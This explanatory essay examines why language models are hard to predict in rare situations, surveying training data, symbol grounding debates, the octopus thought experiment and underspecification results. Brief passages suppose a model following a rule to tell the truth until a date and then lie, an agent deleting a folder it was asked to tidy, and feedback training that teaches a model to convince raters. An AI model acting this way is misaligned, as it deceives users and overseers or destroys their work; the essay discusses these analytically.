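# Why language models are hard to predict in unusual situations, and whether larger models will change that

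## What a language model receives of the world, and what counts as an edge case

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do agents, which write software, search the web or fill in forms with little supervision. These systems handle a wide range of ordinary requests well. In unusual situations they sometimes fail where a person would not, and their makers often cannot tell beforehand when this will happen. One explanation is that people see, touch and move things, whereas a model learns about them mostly from what people have written, so its behaviour is hard to predict where little has been written. Some who hold this view say that bigger models trained on more data will have the same problem. To judge these claims, we need to know what a current model takes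 in.

### How information reaches a model

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and other writing. For nearly all of this text, the model has no direct perception of what is described. The exception is text that is itself the subject matter, such as source code, where the model receives the code rather than a description of it.

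Some of the training text comes from other models. OpenAI generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to add data for domains, languages and tasks where it is scarce. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Text from a model is a less direct record of the world than a person's account, but developers can generate it for subjects that people have written too little about.

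The claim is only partly true of images, of which OpenAI reports more than a billion. A photograph of a bridge records light from the bridge without anyone having to describe it, but the photographer chose the angle, and the model cannot walk around to see the other side. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of access "derivative" because the model receives a ready-made numerical encoding of the picture and does not physically explore the scene. OpenAI also reports more than a million hours each of audio and video, but transcripts, captions or metadata replace part of that material, and a caption is again a description. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists text and images and marks audio and video "Not applicable", while Google's *Public Summary of Training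 Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemma 4 models, includes sound recordings and video as sequences of frames.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The practice settings are called environments. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe them as central to how the leading companies now train models. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue of openly available ones, includes a maze, a set of simulated calendar, messenger and maps apps, and a setting that runs programs the model writes in the language Julia and turns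 the test results into reward.

When a program crashes in such a setting, the model receives the computer's response to its own action rather than a person's description of a crash. The claim that language models have "no direct perception" is therefore false for software, if a test result counts as perception. The simulated calendar is a mixed case, because the model's actions have consequences there, but programmers decided what those consequences would be. The claim applies fully to human preferences, which people give by comparing answers and marking the better one. A good deal of feedback is of this kind, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data.

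Information also arrives while a model runs. A user can attach a document, and a developer can connect a search engine, a code interpreter or a camera. A retrieved document adds another description of the world, while a camera on a robot arm shows its current state, and the system can act and then take another picture. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists manipulating environments in robotics among the model's abilities, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for physical and spatial reasoning that accepts images, video and audio. The claim of "no direct perception" is plainly false for a model that steers a robot by camera. But these inputs normally don't change the model's parameters, so nothing from the camera carries over to the next session unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard document retrieval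 and tools as layers on top of an unchanged core, which make the system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

People take in the world through sight, hearing, touch and the sense of where their limbs are, all at once and throughout the day, whether or not anyone puts it into words. They can also check what they are told. Someone who reads that the ice on a lake will bear their weight can prod it with a stick first. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a loop in which feedback from the world, other people and institutions continually counters error. They also give an example of what text leaves out. In a transcript, "say that again and see what happens" may pass for a neutral remark, although the speaker's voice and distance would have made the threat obvious.

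Most of what an educated adult knows came from other people. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the Sun or seen a virus, and people know their own date of birth because someone told them. A doctor may know a rare disease only from a textbook. For facts like these, people and models differ in degree. The difference is greater for everyday physical knowledge, which people learn by handling things and seldom write down. Philosophers use the word grounding for a connection between a word or internal state and the thing it stands for, whether through perception, action or another causal route. They disagree about whether text alone can supply it. One thought experiment in this dispute imagines an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns only from the messages passing through it.

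### Edge cases and the long tail

The training distribution is the mix of situations in the data a model learned from, together with how often each one occurs. The frequencies matter because of what training minimises. Write p(s) for the share of the data that concerns situation s, and ℓ(s) for the model's average prediction error there. Training pushes down the total

L = Σ p(s) · ℓ(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. If s makes up a millionth of the data, its error enters the total with a weight of one millionth. A model can be badly wrong about s at almost no cost to L, and whatever it gets right there owes much to what it learned elsewhere.

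An edge case is a situation so rare or unusual that the training data contain few or no examples like it. A situation can be new without being much of an edge case. The training data can't include every pair of twelve-digit numbers, but they include many additions, and the same procedure works for all of them. Changing a car tyre on sheet ice with a jack that has already slipped once is more of an edge case, because the web has far less advice on it than on ordinary tyre changes, and the usual advice may be wrong there.

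An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training distribution in a way that could affect the right answer. The term overlaps with "edge case", but a disease with three good articles about it is an edge case that lies inside the training distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a medical abbreviation that the model has never encountered, and notes that performance can drop abruptly when the input switches to another language or to very specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts changes in goals, in the form of the interaction and in hidden assumptions, which can occur even when the wording is familiar. For example, a model that has drafted thousands of refund emails may one day get permission to issue the refunds, and the emails will look the same as before. Inputs also change over time because users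 adapt their prompts to the answers they get.

Researchers can be sure that something is new to a model only if they control its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch, one character at a time, on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. Typos were therefore new to the model by construction. After training, the paper misspelled a chosen share of the words, with one typo in each.

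Nobody outside OpenAI can check how well GPT-6 Astra's training data covers a given question. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab's review of disclosures under the AI Act, found that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most cited Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The lab's running overview, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. So people who call a question an edge case for a commercial model are usually guessing from how odd the question looks.

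Rare situations matter because of volume. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day, and one query in a million presents some particular odd situation. Then

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000,

so the situation turns up about a thousand times a day. The long tail is the very many situations that are each rare but together common. Ten thousand different kinds of one-in-a-million query would make up one per cent of the traffic. These are frequencies in use, which can differ a lot from frequencies in the training data: a product that went on sale last week may fill the queries and be missing from the data altogether.

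### Three things one may fail to predict

"Unpredictable" can refer to any of three questions about a model.

- Will it succeed on this input? Brittleness makes this hard to answer. A brittle model changes its behaviour a great deal after a change in the input that should not matter, or keeps it the same after one that should, as when a chatbot advises walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Success on one version of a question is then poor evidence about the next.
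- What will it do if it fails? The essayist Rohit Krishnan, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, quotes a reply he got from Claude: there are few ways to answer "2+2" correctly and infinitely many ways to be wrong. An agent that fails to tidy a folder might stop and ask, or it might delete the folder. Knowing that it will fail does not settle which.
- How often will it fail? This concerns a large number of inputs taken together. An insurer can forecast the number of house fires next year fairly well without any idea which houses will burn.

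A test can answer one of these questions and leave another open. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 on deliberately difficult cases and long-tail risks, and warns against using the results to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. Such a test can show that a failure exists, but its frequency also depends on how often difficult cases come up, which can't be measured from a set that contains only difficult cases.

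### The access argument

The explanation that traces unpredictable behaviour to indirect knowledge can go by the name of the access argument. It has four steps.

1. A model's knowledge comes mainly through human descriptions. Fast Company Middle East's *This is AI’s core architectural flaw* makes the point with Plato's cave, whose prisoners have only ever seen shadows on a wall: texts are the shadows, and a model has nothing else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues extend the point to images and sound, on the ground that a model receives encodings of them and does not explore.

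2. Descriptions fix the right behaviour only where they are plentiful. Thousands of accounts of a common situation constrain one another, and a model that fits them all has little room to go wrong. For a rare situation there may be two accounts, or none. Language is very uneven in this respect. A limited set of frequent phrasings and standard ways of framing a subject takes up most of the probability, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that generated text keeps drifting back towards it.

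3. In edge cases the behaviour is therefore settled by accidents of training that nobody can foresee. Many different rules fit the same data and come apart only where the data stop. Which of them a model ends up with may depend on the random starting values of its parameters or the order in which the examples came. Krishnan writes that models infer some program that fits the data, which need not be the one their makers meant. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until a certain date and lie afterwards. Every observation before that date fits both.

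4. More of the same data leaves this unchanged. Scale means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power that go into training. In the words of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, it brings "coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access": the model fills in more of the space between known examples and gets no nearer to the things the examples are about. Krishnan is less certain. He allows that scale might solve the problem, but thinks that at some point it will probably not be enough.

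None of these writers asserts the whole chain, and each step could be true or false independently of the others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are mainly concerned that models don't evaluate what they produce, which they think would remain true even if every answer were accurate. Arvan's reasoning does not involve the senses, so step 3 could hold even for a robot with excellent eyesight. Step 3 also most directly concerns whether a model will succeed and what it will do if it fails. As worded, it leaves open whether the rate of failure can be predicted, since accidents can happen at a steady rate even when individual ones are unpredictable. Step 4 is about more data of the same kind. The hope expressed in the Fast Company Middle East article rests on a different kind, from sensors, simulations and the results of actions. A system could use such data to build a world model, which is an internal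 representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, and use that model to predict or plan.

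## Philosophical arguments about learning the world from text

The access argument is older than language models. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made most of it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), against the AI programs of his time, which people built by writing down symbols and explicit rules for combining them. Such a program handles a symbol by its shape alone. It can turn "horse with stripes" into "zebra" without any connection to either animal, and the symbols have meaning only for the person reading the output. Harnad asked how symbols could come to mean something to the system itself.

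Harnad compares the program's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner can't read the characters in any definition, and looking them up only leads to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language. A footnote adds that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, so he was already claiming that more text would make no difference.

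Harnad's solution is to connect some words directly to things through the senses and define the rest in terms of those. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one. So in Harnad's view, descriptions can work in new situations for anyone who already has enough words directly connected to things.

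Another footnote links missing grounding to failure in unusual cases. Programs of the period could answer questions about a scene sensibly but not "know" that a telephone still exists after its user hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad argues that programmers can never foresee all such cases, and that adding rules only connects symbols to more symbols. A simpler explanation is that nobody had written the rule about telephones and the program had no way to learn it. Language models are trained on many stories in which people leave rooms and the furniture stays behind. The telephone example is therefore good evidence that hand-written rules are brittle, but weak evidence that vision would have helped.

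Harnad says that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem only for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols do everything an AI developer wants, he sees no reason to demand more, though he suspects that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### The octopus test

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the problem to language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use "form" for anything about language that one can observe: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

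M ⊆ E × I.

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers may want to convey), and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where someone can use e to convey i. For example, a speaker may use "It's cold in here" to convey a wish that somebody close the window. Understanding means getting from e to i. A listener first works out the expression's conventional meaning, which is the same on every occasion, and then infers the intent from that meaning and what they know about the speaker and the situation. Because text contains expressions but not intents, Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn M, however much text it gets.

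The conclusion follows almost automatically from this definition of meaning. The octopus thought experiment is meant to suggest that the missing half also affects behaviour. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

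O handles small talk well, because chat about the day is mainly social and only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot try the design. The message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, since she reads meaning into the reply herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and if A survived, she would realize that she was not talking to B.

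O fails when the situation is new, so the story illustrates an edge case well. But the cause of the failure is hard to identify, because O has neither perceived a bear nor read about one. B may not have met a bear either. If B can help because of a leaflet read years ago, then O lacked the right text, but if B can help because of a lifetime of handling sticks, then O's problem is that it has no access to the physical world.

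Bender and Koller tried the emergency on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It replied to the plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the question in a story, where a character named Robinson asks a survivalist, and took the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, Robinson was to place the sticks over his head, and then his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. When they prompted the model with "Three plus five equals", they got seven, six, ten, five and a line of dialogue with no number in it. They argued that no pure language model could do such sums.

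Bender and Koller were wrong about the arithmetic. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some rewording, gave reasonable advice about the bear. By 2023 models often gave plausible answers about coconut catapults too, according to the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. GPT-3 had no more contact with bears than GPT-2 did, but it had over 100 billion parameters, against 774 million in the version of GPT-2 that wrote the survivalist's advice, and it was trained on far more text. In these cases scale removed a failure that Bender and Koller had attributed to a lack of access to the world.

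The bear example is still weaker evidence than it seems. As Michael points out, GPT-3's training data almost certainly included advice on handling wildlife, and Branwen had to steer the model toward it. An encounter with a bear is an edge case for the octopus, but it is well within the training distribution of a model trained on the web. We can therefore infer little from later successes on the original prompts about how models behave in situations that the web has not covered.

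Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that models have a great deal of text to learn from. They answer that people keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so O, the octopus in their thought experiment, would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. Memorising many of them might earn high scores on tests that don't require perfection, they add, but it would not amount to human-like understanding. This is the closest their paper comes to a claim about the long tail. The argument assumes that O learns a list, but nothing in the thought experiment prevents O from finding a shorter rule that also covers messages it has never seen.

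Bender and Koller's thesis is also narrower than many summaries of it, because it concerns only systems trained on form alone. They allow that a system can learn meaning from text that comes with other data, to the extent that those data reflect what people intend. In a second thought experiment, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller say the request is deliberately unfair, because the training data don't show how to run a program. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that state what a function should return. Bender and Koller replied that a learner that can identify and interpret such tests already has partial grounding. Michael thinks very little is needed for that, since predicting the next number in a test often amounts to working out what the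 function does. Merrill and colleagues later proved a theorem about what a system can learn from such assertions.

The thesis as Bender and Koller worded it does not cover today's models, because they learn from test results, photographs and human ratings as well as text. The access argument applies to these models only if the additional sources provide too little information, or the wrong kind, to determine how a model behaves in rare situations.

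### What the octopus could work out

Michael reads the octopus test as an illustration rather than an actual test. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they don't specify the test. No series of passed tests can refute this claim, because the next one might be sensitive enough. GPT-2's failures don't confirm it either, because GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, where a cry about a bear may well introduce a joke, and nobody had trained it to give good advice. This explanation is weaker for current chatbots, which companies train to be helpful, so bad advice is a failure at the task they were trained for.

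Michael also argues, more constructively, that very little contact with the world might be enough. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but has no idea what any of the words stands for. It then climbs ashore, and A shows it something light, something dark, something warm and so on. O can now point to lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". In the discussion he quotes, Bender agrees that a little such contact, combined with the structure of language, could in principle get a learner "a long ways". The example resembles Harnad's zebra, except that O learns most of what it needs from text.

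The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that text may reveal what words refer to because its patterns mirror those of the world. If words and things are arranged in the same way, one could align the two arrangements to find which word refers to which thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment in which Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. Li and colleagues could learn precise linear mappings between the two groups' internal representations, and the match improved as the models grew.

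Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the finding but don't think a match is enough for reference. Some mapping exists between almost any two collections, and many different networks of words are internally coherent. Suppose warm and cool colours were mirror images in every respect that people write about. A learner that had them reversed would still fit the text perfectly and converse normally. The mistake would show only when somebody connected the learner to a camera. Real colour vocabulary is asymmetrical, which rules out many such swaps, but the example illustrates a kind of error that more text could not correct and that would stay hidden until the system was put to a new use.

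Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that a concept's meaning comes from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. The word "and" is the clearest example: anyone who knows which inferences it permits knows what it means, though there is no object to point at. Text contains plenty of evidence about such roles, so on this view a model could learn meaning from text. Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a link to something outside language, would say that Piantadosi and Hill are discussing something else. To that extent the disagreement is about how to define "meaning", and observing a model's behaviour cannot settle it.

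Coelho Mollo and Millière keep the notion of reference and argue that some language models achieve it. They first separate five uses of "grounding". A word or internal state may connect to the thing it is about (referential), to sensory or motor representations (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to a partner's understanding in conversation (communicative), or to a store of facts (epistemic). They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other four connect representations to each other and don't explain how any of them comes to be about anything.

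Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories in which an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing because of a causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information through learning or selection, so that it can fail at that function. They argue that testimony can provide the causal link. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words trace back through other speakers to people who have. A language model is one more link in that chain. The function, they argue, comes from training on human feedback. When raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of stating facts correctly, and a false answer then fails by a standard outside language.

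Both halves of the argument can be disputed. On Harnad's account, the word "uranium" has meaning for ordinary speakers because they have seen metal and felt weight, and a text-only model has no such experience to start from. Raters giving feedback reward what they believe to be true, so a model might acquire the function of convincing them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

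A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière helps clarify the idea of access to the world. A future implant records everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network has abundant sensory data, but it still learns only from other people's contact with the world, as a text model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that text models, image models and the imaginary network differ by degree in how much information about the world reaches them.

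### Thinking without senses

Some sceptics go further and hold that a system without senses cannot think at all. The philosopher David Chalmers disputes this in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding* (2023). He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. An early version of the idea is Avicenna's eleventh-century description of a man created floating in the air, eyes covered and limbs apart, who would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers starts with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this seems contradictory, so he takes it to be possible unless someone can show that thought depends on the senses.

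Chalmers then considers ways that thought might depend on the senses. Perhaps all concepts consist of sensory material, or all thought involves the surroundings, the body or action. He finds it plausible that each of these is true of some thought, but doubts that any is true of all thought. For example, the concept "red" may well have a sensory ingredient, but "two" probably doesn't. He describes his arguments as far from conclusive, and claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they don't think.

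A language model takes in and produces text, so he adds language to the imaginary being. It can now learn about Barack Obama much as a newspaper reader does, and refer to him. But it could not fully possess concepts such as red, painful and loud, concepts of bodily actions such as walking and dancing, or perhaps our ordinary concept of space. It also could not use "this" and "that" for objects in view. It would partly grasp these concepts through other people's words, much as people blind from birth know a good deal about colour.

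The limits arise more in some unusual situations than in others. A's emergency involves many of them, because it depends on particular sticks, a particular distance and a grip that will hold, while a contradiction between two clauses of a tax treaty involves hardly any. If such gaps do harm a model's behaviour, the harm should appear mainly in physical situations, and the access argument would then explain only some edge cases.

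Chalmers also asks whether senses improve performance on tasks posed in words. GPT-4 came in a text-only version and one that also took images, and their scores on standardised tests were usually equal or very close. He argues that this is to be expected, because a powerful enough text model should do as well as a model that sees if somebody spelled out in text everything that the images contain. This is good reason to think that it matters little whether information arrives as text or as pictures. But examination questions are not rare situations, and for a rare situation nobody has spelled the information out, so a model may not have it in either form.

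### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, whose views on images and scale are discussed above, recently restated the sceptical position. They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that a language model does something different in kind at each one. They call these differences epistemological fault lines. The last column below shows whether each one involves perception.

| Fault line | What people rely on | What models have instead, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Perception? |
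|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Sights, sounds and social signals | Text | Yes |
| Parsing | Recognising objects, people and intentions in a scene | Text cut into tokens | Yes |
| Experience | Memories of events, an early sense of how objects and people behave, learned concepts | Statistical associations between words | Partly |
| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values | No aims of their own | No |
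| Causality | Causal models and "what if" reasoning | Correlations in text | Only indirectly |
| Metacognition | Noticing uncertainty and withholding judgement | An output in every case | No |
| Value | Moral commitments and real stakes | Probabilities of the next token | No |

So a camera would address two of the seven and part of a third. Even these are not always caused by missing senses. For parsing, the article gives the example of a system that splits "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". Engineers could prevent that by feeding in single letters, as the TinyStories experiment did, without giving the model sight.

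All seven rest on a description of how models produce text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an answer as a walk through a network of tokens, in which the text so far sets the probability of each next step. They infer that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. The description is accurate, but the inference doesn't follow from it. One could also assign probabilities to the next word of a witness in court, and those probabilities wouldn't show whether the witness remembers the accident. To find out whether a model separates true from false, researchers would have to examine how it computes the probabilities internally. The claim about metacognition has a similar weakness. The article treats "I'm not sure" as mere wording when it comes from a model, but researchers can measure whether a model says it more often when it is about to be wrong.

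### Lacking meaning and failing in new situations

Participants in this debate often conflate the conclusion that language models lack meaning or understanding with the conclusion that they will behave badly in new situations, but neither entails the other.

A pocket calculator correctly adds two numbers that no one has ever added before, but few people would say that it understands them. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, also relies on the possibility of correct answers without understanding. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The story would be less convincing if they were worse. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the octopus story in a similar way. The castaways in their version may never notice the switch, yet the intuition remains that the octopus's messages mean nothing to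 it.

People can understand the word "ice" and still drive onto it too fast. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a prey animal that may repeatedly mistake a harmless noise for a predator. They argue that a state represents something because it has the function of representing it, regardless of how accurate it is. If they are right that some language models refer to the world, those models can make mistakes about it, but we can't infer how many they make.

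An argument that a system will behave badly because it doesn't understand meaning needs a further premise. Bender and Koller's premise is that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise its replies. Michael suggests, more tentatively, that the octopus may never learn what causes what, because it only listens. It would then be unable to tell apart two things that always occur together in the messages, and would make mistakes when a rare event that separates them became common. Both premises are about how a system generalises from its data, which experiments can test.

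Michael's premise also implies that the problem is a lack of action rather than a lack of senses. A network that only watches video is just observing, like the octopus, whereas a text-only model that runs its own programs can change one line and observe the result. Some of the evidence about children that Bender and Koller cite also suggests that sensing isn't enough. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television, which has both pictures and sound. However, language models have learned fluent Mandarin without a live speaker, so they may not need what infants need.

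Bad behaviour can also be predictable. When O did not know how to respond about the catapult, it fell back on "Cool idea, great job!" The reply was useless, but anyone who knew this habit could have predicted it. GPT-2's advice about the bear was just as useless, but it was different every time. Assuming that neither system understood a word, a lack of understanding cannot explain why GPT-2 was harder to predict than O.

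## Mathematical results on what text leaves undetermined

Thought experiments can't show how a system generalises from its data, because whoever tells the story decides what the octopus learns. A proof doesn't leave that choice open, but it applies only to an idealised learner, so its relevance to a real model depends on which of its assumptions don't hold for that model.

### What assertions reveal about meaning

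*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) takes up the objection about unit tests and examines how much a learner could learn from them. In the paper, an assertion states whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A programmer who writes "x = 3" and then asserts that x equals 3 reveals what the first line does. Similarly, the English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" refers to one animal in two ways. The paper's learner has an advantage over any reader of text, because it can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets a true answer.

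The learner does not have to find out what the values are. It has to turn each expression e into a representation μ(e), and a second program δ, which can't ask questions, must be able to tell from two representations whether the expressions match:

e and e′ have the same value in context κ ⇔ δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = yes.

If this works for every pair of expressions in every context, the learner emulates the meaning of the language.

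In arithmetic, "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it appears. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if all its expressions behave this way, and they prove that a learner can emulate any such language. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals e, and uses the position of the first match. "2+6" and "8" have the same first match, so they get the same number. The learner can therefore always tell which expressions are equal, even though it never learns their values.

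Emulation can become impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. The paper's example is a family of small programs that print whether n is less than M. Each program states its own n, but they all share M, a hidden number that may be infinite. The learner must work out when "n is less than M" has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about many values of n, the largest of them 1,000, and the two always match. They will keep matching if M is infinite, but if M is 1,001, they will differ from n = 1,001 onwards. Wherever the learner stops asking, it would be wrong for some M, so the task is uncomputable, meaning that no program can do it for every M.

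All of the learner's mistakes are on cases beyond those it asked about, much as edge cases lie beyond the training data. Running the program for n = 1,000 prints "True", which the learner already knew from the assertion, so being able to run programs would not help it. The mistakes therefore don't come from a lack of contact with the world. Telling the learner M would solve the problem.

The least realistic assumption for real models is that the learner must be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. A model that was wrong only for numbers too large for anyone to use would fail this definition, though its errors would never affect a user. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that if n has an upper limit, a learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 30 questions for values up to a billion. They leave open what happens when a learner only has to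 be right with high probability, and they say that they prove nothing about natural languages.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Step 3 of the access argument holds that accidents of training settle what a model does in edge cases. The most direct support for it comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers usually test a model f on fresh examples from the training distribution P and measure its average error there:

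R(f) = average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over examples (X, Y) from P,

where ℓ is the error on one example. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models whose R is about equally low. The data do not favour any of these models over the others. If the models behave differently outside P, their behaviour there depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates a model's starting parameters.

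The paper's simplest example uses error-free data and a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. At first nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 5 (0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1) and β = 0.15 with D = 20 (0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1) fit equally well. With the first pair, about 6% of the population have the disease at the peak, and with the second, about 30% do. In the paper's simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. More early case counts would not have helped, but a doctor could have found D by recording how long patients stayed infectious.

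D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a simple neural network with a random first layer, in the limit of very many neurons and data points. Two copies with different random layers have the same error on ordinary inputs, but a certain small shift in the inputs triples one copy's error and hardly affects the other's. They chose the shift to harm that copy as much as possible, so the result does not show that a naturally occurring unusual situation would have the same effect.

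Their experiments come closer to the unusual situations that arise in practice. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On standard photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the best models on standard photographs were not reliably the best on pixelated ones. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, two of the classifiers disagreed about 51% of the time, compared with 25% for standard photographs of the same kinds of object. For a larger model pretrained on far more images, disagreement was 25% on the unusual photographs and 9% on the standard ones. This lower disagreement may not be an effect of scale, because all copies of the larger model started from the same pretrained parameters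 and differed only in the last stage of training, so they had less opportunity to diverge.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language when they trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores all matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then measured, for many professions, whether each version rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". These preferences had a correlation of 0.7 with American employment statistics in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

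Some failures outside the training distribution don't come from underspecification, which makes copies of a model differ. For example, a classifier for skin cancer learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the marks improve predictions on the training data. We would expect every copy of the classifier to have the same defect, so testing one copy tells us about the others.

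The theory applies less to current chatbots for two reasons. It assumes that the training data contain nothing about the unusual case, but current models are trained on much of the web, which includes many cases that would have been unusual for BERT. A company also releases one particular model, whose seed is already fixed, and can test it as often as it likes, so only cases that nobody thought of testing remain uncertain. The seed can still matter in larger models, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between seeds, more than any change to the data or the training recipe had produced. All three versions reasoned in Greek and at similar length, so the seed affected whether the model succeeded much more than how it approached the task.

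### Facts that appear only once

Underspecification concerns rules that fit the same data. Some facts follow from no rule at all, and a learner that has not come across them can only guess. How many such facts remain can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. If n observations come independently from an unchanging distribution, then

chance that the next observation is new ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / n.

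Suppose 50,000 items have each appeared exactly once in 1,000,000 observations. The chance that the next observation is a new item is then about 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5%. This estimate uses the items seen once because they could easily have been missed, as many similar items were.

How fast this chance falls depends on the distribution. If it falls as n to the power −0.4, tenfold more data multiplies it by 10^−0.4 ≈ 0.40, which gives 2%, and a hundredfold more data gives about 0.8%. Meanwhile, the number of items seen exactly once rises from 50,000 to about 200,000 and then to about 800,000. So with more data, surprises can become rarer even as the number of barely known items grows.

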